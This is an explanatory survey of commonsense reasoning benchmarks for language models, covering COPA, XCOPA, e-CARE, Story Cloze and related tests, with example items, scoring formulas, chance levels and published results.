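# Commonsense reasoning benchmarks for language models: COPA, CommonsenseQA, Story Cloze and related tests

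## What a commonsense benchmark asks of a language model

Commonsense reasoning benchmarks are sets of short multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as why things happen, what usually comes next, what objects are good for, and how people react to one another. Researchers use them to compare language models, which are programs that predict and produce text. Nearly any adult can answer the questions without preparation. A question and its answer options are called an item, the wrong options are called distractors, and the answer key lists the options that the benchmark's makers count as correct.

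COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, dates from 2011 and has about the simplest format of these benchmarks. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) illustrates it with the premise "The man lost his balance on the ladder". The question is what happened as a result, and the options are "He fell off the ladder" and "He climbed up the ladder".

People answer without hesitation, although the premise contains very little information. It omits how high the man stood, what he was doing, how used he was to ladders and whether he was drunk, all of which Gordon and colleagues list as things a reader wonders about. It also omits the general facts that decide the answer, which the reader has to supply: a person on a ladder is above the ground, balance keeps him there, an unsupported body falls, and climbing requires the control he has just lost. In other COPA items, the task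 is to choose the cause of an event instead of its result. In one, a man fell unconscious, and the options are that an assailant struck him on the head or that the assailant took his wallet. Both options fit a robbery, so the reader has to know that a blow to the head can cause unconsciousness.

### Common sense has no agreed definition

Researchers often use "commonsense knowledge" to mean the ordinary facts that most people share, and "commonsense reasoning" to mean the use of those facts to draw conclusions about a particular situation. They usually explain both ideas with examples. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus ask whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

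Researchers agree more easily on examples of common sense than on a definition. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) argue that the field has never properly defined it. They propose that it is the ability to use ordinary knowledge, gained from experience, effectively in pursuit of ordinary practical goals. An older, much-cited description from the makers of ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, instead treats common sense as a body of knowledge, the millions of basic facts that most people know. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed the definitions in use and found that only a handful of foundational or theoretical works gave any defining features. Most papers offered a sentence or a paragraph of description and cited an earlier paper.

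Part of the difficulty is the subject itself. Davis and Marcus point out that several domains of commonsense knowledge, such as plans and goals or dealings between people, are only partly understood, and that it is hard to determine how general a piece of commonsense knowledge is. Presumably nobody stores the specific fact that a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in it. But a general rule about sharp objects and holes would have to cover nails in wood and staples in paper while excluding a pin put into water, which leaves no hole.

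Researchers also disagree about whether commonsense knowledge can be usefully separated from other knowledge. Do and colleagues distinguish it from what they call referenced knowledge, the kind found in encyclopedias, textbooks and expert manuals. CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions, includes an item about electrons being smaller than mesons, which is plainly textbook knowledge. In Do and colleagues' analysis, the two features that best distinguished the kinds of knowledge were whether a person can acquire the knowledge through their own experience or observation and whether it rests only on mutual belief. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom they quote, argues instead that the boundaries are too vague to be worth sharpening and that one may as well study the use of world knowledge in general.

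In practice, a benchmark's items define "commonsense" for anyone reading its score, so two benchmarks can both use the word and have rather little in common. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) criticizes many question-answering benchmarks for having developed ad hoc, with little sign of a formal theory behind them.

Brachman and Levesque's deeper objection is that knowing obvious facts differs from using them at the right moment. A person could win a trivia game about whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow and still act foolishly. This seems right, and it applies to every benchmark described here, since each item supplies a ready-made question and the model never has to detect a problem unprompted. Gordon and colleagues chose this format because they wanted answers that a computer could grade and that would still stand in for what readers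 imagine. Such answers can show that a piece of knowledge is available when the model is asked for it, but not that the model would have used it unasked.

### Plausible conclusions and entailed ones

A sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The man lost his balance on the ladder" entails that the man was on a ladder. It does not entail that he fell, because he might have grabbed a gutter. That he fell is a plausible conclusion, meaning that it is reasonable given the information but further facts can overturn it. If we learn that he wore a harness clipped to the wall, we can no longer reasonably conclude that he fell, even though the original sentence is still true. Logicians call such inferences defeasible. Davis and Marcus give the standard example that birds can fly by default, but penguins are an exception.

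Gordon and colleagues built COPA around this difference. Both options in an item are conceivable, the premise entails neither, and the task is to pick the more plausible one. An option can be fairly unlikely and still be correct, as long as the other is even less likely.

The literature sometimes uses the words "entailment" and "contradiction" loosely. In the Story Cloze Test, a model reads four sentences of a story and picks one of two endings. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) liken the right ending to an entailed sentence and the wrong one to a contradiction. But in one of their stories, Karen's new roommate asks her along to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The wrong ending, that Karen hated her roommate, would be odd but doesn't contradict anything in the story.

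If plausibility is the standard, the answer key depends on what people agree about rather than on proof. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this for MC-TACO, their benchmark about time, in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*. They argue that common sense is what most people agree on, so any one person may sometimes disagree with the key.

### How a language model assigns probability to text

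A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual training, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. At every position it produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of these steps. For a continuation with tokens x1, x2 and x3 after a context c:

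P(x1 x2 x3 | c) = P(x1 | c) × P(x2 | c, x1) × P(x3 | c, x1, x2)

Multiplying many small probabilities gives unmanageably small numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood. Suppose that after "The man lost his balance on the ladder, so he", a model gives "fell" a probability of 0.4 and then "off" a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.2 and its natural logarithm is about −1.6. If "climbed" gets 0.02 and "up" then gets 0.5, the product is 0.01 and the logarithm is about −4.6. The option with the logarithm nearer zero counts as the model's choice, in this case the fall, even though the model has not generated any text. Mostafazadeh and colleagues suggested this comparison for their two story endings. Other scoring rules are possible, and this one tends to favour short options because each further token can only lower the product.

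Text probability is an imperfect measure of plausibility because the model estimates how likely people are to write a sentence, and people seldom write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) note in *PIQA* that hardly anyone writes that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. A true and obvious statement can therefore be rare in print, while unlikely events often appear in stories.

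### Fine-tuned, zero-shot and few-shot testing

Two people can run the same model on the same items and still have run different tests, depending on what the model saw beforehand.

A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples of the task. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words. For each of the three answers, they joined the situation, the question and the answer into a single string and fed it to the model. A small added network turned each result into one number. They then converted the three numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Each is the probability that an answer is the keyed one, rather than the probability of its text. Training adjusted the model on tens of thousands of items with known answers.

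In zero-shot testing, the model gets no training on the benchmark and no worked examples. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) included an early version of this among their comparisons in *CommonsenseQA*. They took a language model trained on other text, rewrote some questions as statements, and picked the answer whose text had the highest probability. For example, the question of what is usually next to a door, with the candidate "wall", became "Wall is usually next to a door". Few-shot testing puts a few solved items in the prompt before the question, without changing the model's parameters.

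Zhou and colleagues thought that a model should already have the necessary knowledge of the world before it is tested, and they provided their development items mainly to define the task. There is a good argument for this view, since fine-tuning can teach a model how a particular benchmark's distractors tend to read, which is of no use anywhere else. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) concluded in *HellaSwag* that BERT's success on an earlier benchmark, SWAG, came largely from learning such patterns. Zero-shot scores have a weakness too. Anand and colleagues observe that the same model can behave quite differently when a task is framed differently, so a poor result may reflect a clumsy prompt. Whichever test of common sense is fairer, fine-tuned and zero-shot scores should not be listed in the same column.

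Zellers and colleagues also report "zero-shot" results, but they mean a fine-tuned model's accuracy on categories of activity that they held out of its training. Most later writers would not call that zero-shot.

### Relation types and chance levels

The benchmarks differ most in the relation that an item turns on. Five types cover them.

A causal relation links an event to its cause or effect. A temporal relation concerns what happens next, how long something lasts or how often it occurs. In one HellaSwag item, a woman is outside chasing a dog she wants to bathe, and the plausible continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. MC-TACO covers duration, order, typical time, frequency and whether a state persists. When asked how long a company chairman spoke, a model should accept thirty minutes and one hour but reject nine hours.

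Social relations connect a situation to people's motives, feelings and likely next actions. In one Social IQa item, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the correct answer is that Alex will want to mop up, rather than taste the food or run around in it. Physical relations concern the properties of objects and what people can do with them. In a PIQA item about making an outdoor pillow, the choice is between blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag. In some other PIQA items, both solutions would work, but one is more convenient.

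A semantic relation connects two concepts, such as an object and its usual place or a thing and what it can do. CommonsenseQA takes these relations from ConceptNet, which links a waterfall, a bridge and a valley to a river by the relation AtLocation. Of these three, only the waterfall correctly answers a question about where on a river one could hold up a cup to catch water.

These types overlap. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) sorts its items into social ones, about two people, and physical ones, about two objects. One of the social items is as much about time as about people. Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school.

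Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 1/n when one of n options is correct. On COPA it is 50%. Gordon notes on the benchmark's official page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, that the position of the correct option is randomized to ensure this.

| Benchmark | Relation tested | The model receives | The model chooses | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causal | A one-sentence premise and a question about its cause or result | The more plausible of two sentences | 50% |
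| Story Cloze | Temporal and causal | The first four sentences of a story | One of two endings | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Temporal | The start of an event description or how-to passage | One of four continuations | 25% |
| MC-TACO | Temporal | A sentence and a question about time | "Likely" or "unlikely" for each candidate answer; several may be likely | 8.1% exact match; 36.2% F1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Semantic | A question | One of five short answers | 20% |
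| Social IQa | Social | A short situation and a question | One of three answers | 33.3% |
| PIQA | Physical | A practical goal | One of two solutions | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Social and physical | A sentence with a blank | One of two names or nouns to fill it | 50% |

MC-TACO uses two scores because a question can have several right answers. Exact match is the share of questions on which the model labels every candidate correctly. F1 is more lenient. It combines precision (the share of answers the model marked likely that are likely according to the key) with recall (the share of the key's likely answers that the model found), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over questions. Guessing by coin toss labels all of three candidates correctly one time in eight, and all of nine one time in 512, so the random exact-match score depends on how many candidates the questions have.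 Giving every candidate the same label can score higher than random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that marking everything unlikely reaches 17.4% exact match and marking everything likely reaches 49.8% F1, so a model should have to beat those figures too.

Equal scores also mean different things on benchmarks with different chance levels. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the items and guesses the rest. If the chance level is c, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. A score of 60% then implies k = 0.2 on a two-option benchmark and k = 0.5 on a five-option one. Real models don't divide items so neatly into known and guessed, but this estimate is a better first reading than a comparison of the raw scores.

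### What a user has to settle, in order

The relation comes first, since it determines which benchmarks are candidates. Someone building a household robot, for example, has more reason to look at PIQA than at Story Cloze. The scoring rule comes next. This means deciding whether to compare log-likelihoods, and with what correction for length, or to have the model write out its answer, and whether to fine-tune it first. It is best to fix the rule before seeing any results, because afterward it is tempting to keep whichever rule gives the best score.

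*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning, names three common problems with reasoning benchmarks: they rely on multiple choice, their test items leak into training data, and they lack consistent human scores for comparison. Anyone using a benchmark should check for these problems, run a model on the answer options without the question, and check whether people accept the answer key.

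Once a high COPA score has passed these checks, it supports the claim that a model can pick the better of two stated causes or results. The claim that the model would think of a fall on its own while planning a job that involves a ladder requires evidence from tasks of that kind.

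## Testing causes and results with COPA

COPA has 1,000 items like the one about the ladder, half about causes and half about results. In a result item on Gordon's page for the benchmark, someone tipped a bottle, and the liquid inside either froze or poured out. In a cause item, a man broke his toe, either because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot.

As with the ladder, both options are possible and neither is certain. The bottle might have been corked, and the liquid could have frozen on a cold enough night. The hole in the sock is more plausible as a result of the accident than as its cause, so a reader who ignored whether the question asked for a cause or a result would have a harder choice.

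### How the items came about

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon created COPA and wrote the items themselves. Goodwin, Rink and colleagues (2012), in *UTDHLT*, report that the topics came from randomly chosen personal stories on blogs and from a Library of Congress list of subject headings for pictures. COPA's creators wrote the wrong answers to thwart programs that only look for associated words. In one item a man closed his umbrella, and the possible causes are that he got out of the car or that he approached the building. Umbrellas are associated with both, so the reader has to know that people open an umbrella on leaving a car and close it when they reach shelter.

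People then answered the items, and Gordon and colleagues report an agreement of 0.965 between raters, measured as Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 95 of 100 two-option items and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. Researchers commonly interpret a kappa of 0.81 or higher as almost perfect agreement. COPA's creators replaced the 26 items on which two raters disagreed with items that drew perfect agreement. This replacement also raises any human score measured afterward.

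COPA has 1,000 items, split randomly into 500 for development (trying out and adjusting a system) and 500 for the final test. It has no training set, so a system must get its causal knowledge elsewhere.

### Pointwise mutual information

The first systems got it by counting words. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would if they were unrelated:

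PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of text windows (stretches of, say, 25 words) that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. For unrelated words the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

For the tipped bottle, suppose that a collection has one million windows, that "tipped" occurs in 1,000 of them and "poured" in 2,000, and that 40 windows contain both. The number expected by chance is 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 windows. The ratio of the actual count to the expected count is 20, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 3.0. Now suppose that "froze" occurs in 500 windows, one of which also contains "tipped". The expected count is 0.5, so the ratio is 2 and the PMI is about 0.7. The program picks the alternative in which the liquid poured out because its PMI is higher. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps very common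 words from scoring high just because they occur near most other words.

A sentence contains several words, so a system also needs a rule for combining the scores of many pairs. Goodwin and colleagues took the highest score among all pairs of short phrases. For a girl who wanted to wear earrings, their best match with "pierced ears" scored −10.9 and their best match with "tattoo" scored −12.8, so the program correctly had her ears pierced. (Their way of counting pushed all the scores down, and only the order mattered.)

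They also scored pairs of events that news stories linked in time. In one of their own examples, the program chose the right answer for a poor reason. It had to decide whether a dog barked because the cat lounged on the couch or because a knock sounded at the door. "Knock" and "bark" scored 5.78, only slightly more than the 5.60 for "lounge" and "bark". The knock sentence had a much higher total because the program added up the scores, and a second event word in that sentence, "sound", added another 5.27.

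PMI can't distinguish a cause from its result, however much text is used to compute it. Swapping x and y in the formula doesn't change the score, so "hammer" and "toe" get the same score whether the hammer is the cause or the result.

### The 2012 results and the organizers' doubt

COPA became Task 7 of SemEval-2012, a workshop where teams test their systems on the same data. Several groups registered, but only Goodwin and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Dallas, submitted results. Their PMI system, which drew on 8.4 million news documents, scored 61.8%. Their second system added the event pairs, a count of positive and negative words, and 24 hand-written grammatical patterns for phrases such as "X brought on Y". It scored 63.4%, but chance could easily produce a difference of 1.6 points (p = 0.411).

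Earlier systems had done about as well. PMI computed over the English books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, scored 58.8%. In *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011) compared several statistical and retrieval methods for drawing causal information from personal stories, and a simple PMI score did best. It scored 65.2% when computed over nearly one million blog stories and 65.4% over 10.4 million, a difference of one correct answer on the 500 test items.

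Gordon and colleagues attributed the advantage of blogs over books and news to their closeness to COPA's subject matter. That closeness comes partly from how COPA was made, since its makers drew some of the topics from a collection of blog stories. None of the differences among scores from 61.8% to 65.4% was statistically significant. At this level of accuracy, 500 items leave a margin of error of about four points either way. The COPA download includes a program that tests such differences by randomly swapping answers between two systems thousands of times and counting how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

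People score about 99%. Given the gap between human and system scores, the organizers doubted that large text collections could readily supply the knowledge COPA requires. They found it hard to imagine human-level results even from a program that identified every causal relation in a vast collection of similar stories. Systems might instead have to treat each premise as a new state of the world and work out what could have led to it and what could follow.

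Models trained mainly on text have since reached human accuracy, so the doubt about text as a source was wrong. The organizers' narrower claim, that simple statistics on nearby words are not enough, has held up. Their proposal about imagined states of the world is harder to judge, because accuracy alone does not show how a model chose its answers.

### SuperGLUE and the rise to human level

In 2019 COPA became one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection that reports a single average score for language understanding. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but current systems could not. They divided COPA's 500 development items into 400 for training and 100 for validation, and kept the 500 test items. Researchers had first used COPA to test knowledge gathered elsewhere, but now they routinely fine-tuned models on COPA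 itself, so its scores no longer measured the same thing.

BERT, fine-tuned on the 400 items, scored 70.6% on the test set. When Wang and colleagues first trained it on SWAG, a larger set of questions about what happens next, the score rose to 73.8%. On the 100 validation items, the same step raised accuracy from 69% to 78%. The gain was nine points there but only about three on the larger test set, which is a good reason to distrust COPA results based on the validation items alone. The best published score as of May 2019 was 84.4%.

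SuperGLUE reports human accuracy of 100% on COPA, based on the majority vote of five crowd workers on each of 100 test items. The workers had first practised on up to 30 items with the answers shown, and only those who scored at or above the median went on. A perfect result on 100 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so it does not contradict the earlier 99%. Neither figure measures the accuracy of one untrained person working alone.

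Because COPA has only 400 training items, results varied widely with the model's random starting point. Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2021), in *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning by Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, many times from different starting points. They turned every item into a sentence with "because" in the middle, putting the premise first for cause items and last for result items, so that the model had only one relation to learn. Test accuracy averaged 86.2% but ranged from 82.8% to 88.8%. Adding 76 training items in which synonyms replaced some words raised the average to 87.4% and narrowed the spread. They also tested on Balanced COPA, a variant that removes wording clues in the options. T5, a larger model from Google, held the COPA record at the time.

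Later models no longer needed the training items. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 zero-shot. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 99.1%.

| System | Without training on COPA items | Fine-tuned on COPA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, Project Gutenberg | 58.8% | | Gordon and colleagues |
| PMI, 10.4 million blog stories | 65.4% | | Gordon and colleagues |
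| BERT | | 70.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| BERT, trained on SWAG first | | 73.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, average of several runs | | 86.2% | Staliūnaitė and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 75.2% | | Chi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 93.7% | | Chi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | | Chi and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | | Chi and colleagues |

A model that scores 99% on COPA gets about five of the 500 items wrong, which is too few errors to compare strong models by. COPA can still be useful for testing small models or for catching a mistake in a test set-up. If a recent large model scores 70%, the most likely cause is an error in the prompt or the scoring.

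Chi and colleagues doubt that the high scores reflect reasoning. COPA and its answers have been public since 2011, and they think it was probably in the models' training data. For comparison, they made new items from BBC and Guardian articles published in early 2024, after the models' training data ended. Claude 3 Opus scored 69.2% on the harder set of new items. They conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training data and seldom infer anything new.

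The drop is large, but the new items differ from COPA in more than age. GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to invent misleading cause-effect pairs and wrote both the items and their answers. The items also come with background passages, which COPA lacks. They may be harder or have a less reliable answer key. The comparison is a reason to worry about COPA scores, but it does not show how much of the 99.1% is recall.

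### XCOPA: the same items in 11 languages

Nearly all commonsense benchmarks at the time were in English, although expectations about ordinary situations vary between cultures. Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) therefore had COPA's 100 validation and 500 test items translated into Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese to create *XCOPA*. They chose languages from 11 families and deliberately included some with little text online.

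Each language had one translator, who answered the English version of each item before translating it. This provided 11 new checks of the answer key. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure that handles more than two raters) of 0.911 on the test items. About 2.4% of individual answers differed from the majority answer.

Some of these differences were cultural. In one item, a judge pounds the gavel, and the cause is either an uproar in the courtroom or the jury announcing its verdict. This is puzzling for anyone who has never seen an American trial. But Ponti and colleagues examined the disputed validation items and found that 87.5% seemed ambiguous in any culture. For example, a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case might finalize his theory or scrap it.

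Translation caused difficulties too. Bowling balls, parking meters and mortgages have no everyday word in some of the languages, so translators paraphrased, substituted something similar or borrowed the foreign word. In Tamil and Haitian Creole, they replaced "faucet" with the word for "pipe". Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Mandarin have no grammatical tense, so the reader has to infer the order of events from the situation.

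The best multilingual model in the original experiments averaged 69.1% after training on English Social IQa and COPA items, and the models did no better than guessing in Haitian Creole and Quechua, which were absent from their training text. Machine-translating the items back into English and giving them to an English-only model usually worked better. That method reached 86.0% for Mandarin and 71.4% for Thai, against 88.4% on the English originals, but the translation service did not cover Quechua. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat the earlier RoBERTa result by 14% with four worked examples in the prompt.

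A smaller model's accuracy on XCOPA can vary widely by language. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports a zero-shot average of 56.7% for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. It scores 65.8% in Italian and 65.0% in Mandarin, but 51.6% in Quechua, 50.6% in Haitian Creole and 48.6% in Estonian. With a standard error of about 2.2 points, the last three scores are indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. XCOPA results are best reported separately for each language, because the average hides these differences.

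### e-CARE: more items, with explanations

COPA's small size makes it easy to overfit, and a correct choice doesn't show whether a model understands why the cause has its effect. *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with 21,324 items in COPA's format, each with a written explanation. In one, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire. The right option is that his fingers immediately feel burnt, the wrong option is that the block stays the same, and the explanation is that copper conducts heat well.

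Du and colleagues took general statements from a large database to serve as explanations, and asked annotators to write a cause and an effect that each statement would explain. The same annotator then wrote a distractor as close as possible to the right answer. Du and colleagues then used adversarial filtering to replace distractors that a model could spot from the wording alone. After this filtering, models that weren't shown the premise scored between 54% and 56%.

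With the premise, BERT did best of the fine-tuned models, at 75.4%. People scored 92% on a sample of 200 items, though they could also answer that neither option was plausible. In Chi and colleagues' zero-shot tests, Claude 3 Opus scored 86.1%, 13 points below its COPA score. The items themselves may explain part of that gap, since people also do worse on e-CARE than on COPA. Some of the knowledge tested is closer to school science than to daily life. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, rock dissolves in hydrochloric acid because acid is corrosive.

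The second e-CARE task is to write the explanation. Du and colleagues score it by how much it raises the estimated causal strength between cause and effect:

CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

In the CEQ score, C is the cause, E is the effect and X is the explanation, which the scoring program adds to either C or E, whichever gives the higher causal strength. Causal strength is calculated with a variant of PMI that divides the number of times two words occur together by the product of their separate frequencies, with one frequency raised to the power 0.66. Because of this exponent, the order of the words matters, unlike in PMI. The measure is still based on co-occurrence, so a high CEQ score is rather weak evidence that an explanation is good.

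### What a COPA item leaves untested

Each COPA item links one event to one other, whereas everyday explanations often involve several steps. For example, rain floods a road, which delays a bus, which makes a student miss an exam. A COPA item could offer the rain as the cause of the missed exam, and a model could choose it without inferring that the bus was late. Chi and colleagues' new items are also limited to single links, because the team excluded cases with several cause-effect pairs or intervening events.

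COPA also has no questions about interventions (what will happen if someone changes something) or counterfactuals (how a past event would have gone if someone had acted differently), though advice on avoiding accidents depends on both. A model can pick the hammer as the cause of the broken toe and still be unable to tell whether giving everyone in a workshop steel-capped boots will reduce injuries, or whether such boots would have saved that toe.

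COPA does not test whether a model can distinguish a cause from a strong association. Open umbrellas and wet streets go together because rain causes both, but closing the umbrellas would not dry the streets. COPA's design does not require any distractor to share a common cause with the premise in this way. Most distractors are on the same topic as the premise but have no close causal link to it in either direction.

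An experiment by Ponti and colleagues supports this reading. They hid the question, so their fine-tuned model could not tell whether it was looking for a cause or a result. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 64.4% in Tamil but barely changed in Italian, going from 72.6% to 72.8%. Evidently, a model can answer many items just by finding the option that belongs with the premise.

Other benchmarks cover these abilities. CLadder (2023) contains questions generated from causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what), and InterveneBench covers interventions and the design of causal studies. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which cites both, tests how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it. These are better starting points than COPA for evaluating a model that will choose a remedy or plan an experiment.

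## Testing the course of events with Story Cloze, HellaSwag and MC-TACO

A COPA item contains a single event, and the model picks its cause or its result. Story Cloze, HellaSwag and MC-TACO test knowledge of how events unfold: how a story ends, what somebody does next, and how long things take.

One of the Story Cloze items from Mostafazadeh and colleagues, slightly reworded, begins with these four sentences:

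1. Jim gets his first credit card in college.
2. He has no job, so he buys everything on the card.
3. By the time he has graduated, he owes $10,000.
4. He realizes that it was foolish to spend so much.

In the two possible endings, Jim either makes a plan to repay the money or opens another credit card. Plenty of people in debt open another card, so the wrong ending is realistic in itself. It fits this story badly because Jim has just seen his mistake.

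### The Narrative Cloze Test and how it failed

Story Cloze replaced the Narrative Cloze Test, which Chambers and Jurafsky introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008). They designed it to measure how well a program had learned scripts, the standard sequences of events in familiar situations. In a restaurant, for example, customers enter, sit down and ask for menus.

The test reduces each news story to the verbs attached to its main character. In one example, a football player named McCann throws two interceptions, his team pulls him aside and tells him he will start, and he completes his first two passes. This gives a chain of five events: he threw, someone pulled him, someone told him, he started, he completed. The tester hides one event, and the program ranks thousands of candidate verbs for the gap. The score is the average rank of the hidden verb, so lower is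 better.

Chambers and Jurafsky made 740 such gaps from 69 news stories. Their program used pointwise mutual information, as the early COPA systems did, but counted only pairs of verbs that shared a character. On average, it ranked the hidden verb 1,160th out of about 9,000 candidates, compared with 1,826th when it ignored who took part. Chambers and Jurafsky did not expect people to solve these items either, and offered the test only as a way to compare programs.

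*Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* (Chambers, 2017) describes how later researchers changed the test in ways that ruined it. They extracted the chains with software instead of by hand, and left its errors in. They also kept repeated events, which the original test had left out. A chain from a news report could then contain "said" five times among ten events, so a program that always answered "said" would fill half the gaps correctly. With repeats removed, it would get one in six right. Forms of "said" made up about 20% of the data.

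A program could therefore do well by predicting common verbs. In one chain, a player scored, headed and challenged. The program that only counted verbs predicted "said" and "told", while the one using mutual information predicted "scored", "beat" and "led". The second list shows more knowledge of sport, but it could easily earn a lower score. Chambers also found that mutual information put the right verb in its top 50 for 3.8% of gaps, and that ignoring rare verbs raised this to 39.1%. Published conclusions about which method was best had depended heavily on settings like this one.

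Chambers helped create both tests and thought the older one could still be useful if people chose the chains by hand. Story Cloze met that requirement, since people wrote and checked every item.

### How the stories and endings came about

Mostafazadeh and colleagues first collected stories by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write five-sentence stories about anything they liked, with at most 70 characters per sentence. Each story had to be realistic, have a clear beginning and end, and contain nothing irrelevant. The instructions gave a bad example, in which a puppy challenges a kitten to basketball, and a good one with the same plot about Bill and Sam. The 932 workers submitted 49,895 stories, of which the team approved 49,255. This collection, ROCStories, later grew to about 98,000 stories.

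To make the test, the team removed the last sentence from 13,500 of the stories. Workers then wrote a right and a wrong ending for each. Both endings had to mention at least one character from the story and make sense when read alone, so that the wrong one was not simply absurd.

Joining each ending to its story produced 27,000 complete stories. Three people rated each one −1, 0 or 1 for whether it was meaningful and coherent. The team kept an item only if all three gave a 1 to the story with the right ending and a 0 to the story with the wrong ending. That left 3,742 items, about 28% of those written, which the team split evenly into a validation set and a test set.

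People score 100% on these items. The filter largely guarantees that score, because it removed every item the raters had doubts about. The score shows that the answer key is clear, but it does not measure how often people agree about how stories end.

### The first scores, and what the models needed to read

Always choosing the first ending gives 51.3% on the test set. The best of the original systems, a neural network, scored 58.5%. It turned the four sentences and each ending into lists of numbers and chose the ending whose list was most similar to the story's. The method from the Narrative Cloze Test scored 47.8% when trained on news and 49.4% when trained on ROCStories, no better than guessing. It reduced each sentence to a verb and its grammatical link to a character, so going to a homeless shelter counted as the same event as going to the beach.

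Scores rose quickly in 2017, when ten teams submitted results to a competition. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (Mihaylov and Frank, 2017) lists the best score as 75.2%. Much of the improvement came from a change in training data. The ROCStories collection has no wrong endings, so anyone training on it has to create some, usually by taking endings from other stories. The leading teams instead trained on the 1,871 validation items, which include wrong endings written by people.

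*A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) measured the effect of the training data. The same kind of network scored 62.7% after training on ROCStories with borrowed endings and 76.5% after training on the validation items. It received only the fourth sentence of each story and the endings. A version that received all four sentences scored lower, at 71.6%.

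Srinivasan and colleagues trained the full-story version only once, and 1,871 items are few from which to learn how four sentences fit together, so we can't safely conclude that the first three sentences do harm. They suggest that the workers may have concentrated on the fourth sentence when they wrote the endings. In Jim's story, the fourth sentence is enough to choose the right ending, because someone who has just realized that he spent foolishly is more likely to plan a repayment than to open another card. Other classifiers did nearly as well from the endings alone. A good Story Cloze score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a whole story, which is what the test was meant to measure.

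### Sentence order and event order

The Story Cloze paper also tests whether its stories carry information about time. Five people put the shuffled sentences of each story back in order, for 50 stories selected from the most reliable writers and 50 random ones. They restored the original order perfectly in 95.2% of the 250 attempts on the selected stories and 82.4% of those on the random ones. The selected stories contained hardly any words such as "first" or "then", so people must have relied mostly on other knowledge, for example that someone loses a phone before searching for it.

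Part of that other knowledge is about storytelling. A story usually opens by introducing its characters and closes with an outcome, so a person could place the first and last sentences correctly without knowing anything about the events. People placed those two sentences correctly more often than most of the others.

In a different analysis, experts marked the time relations between events in 20 stories, using a simplified version of a standard scheme called TimeML. Sentence order matched the order of events only 55% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a story can have one natural order of telling without reporting events in the order they happened. For example, Jim's lack of a job appears in the second sentence, but he presumably had no job before he got the card and still had none while using it. Of the time links the experts marked, 62% were "before" and 10%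 were "simultaneous".

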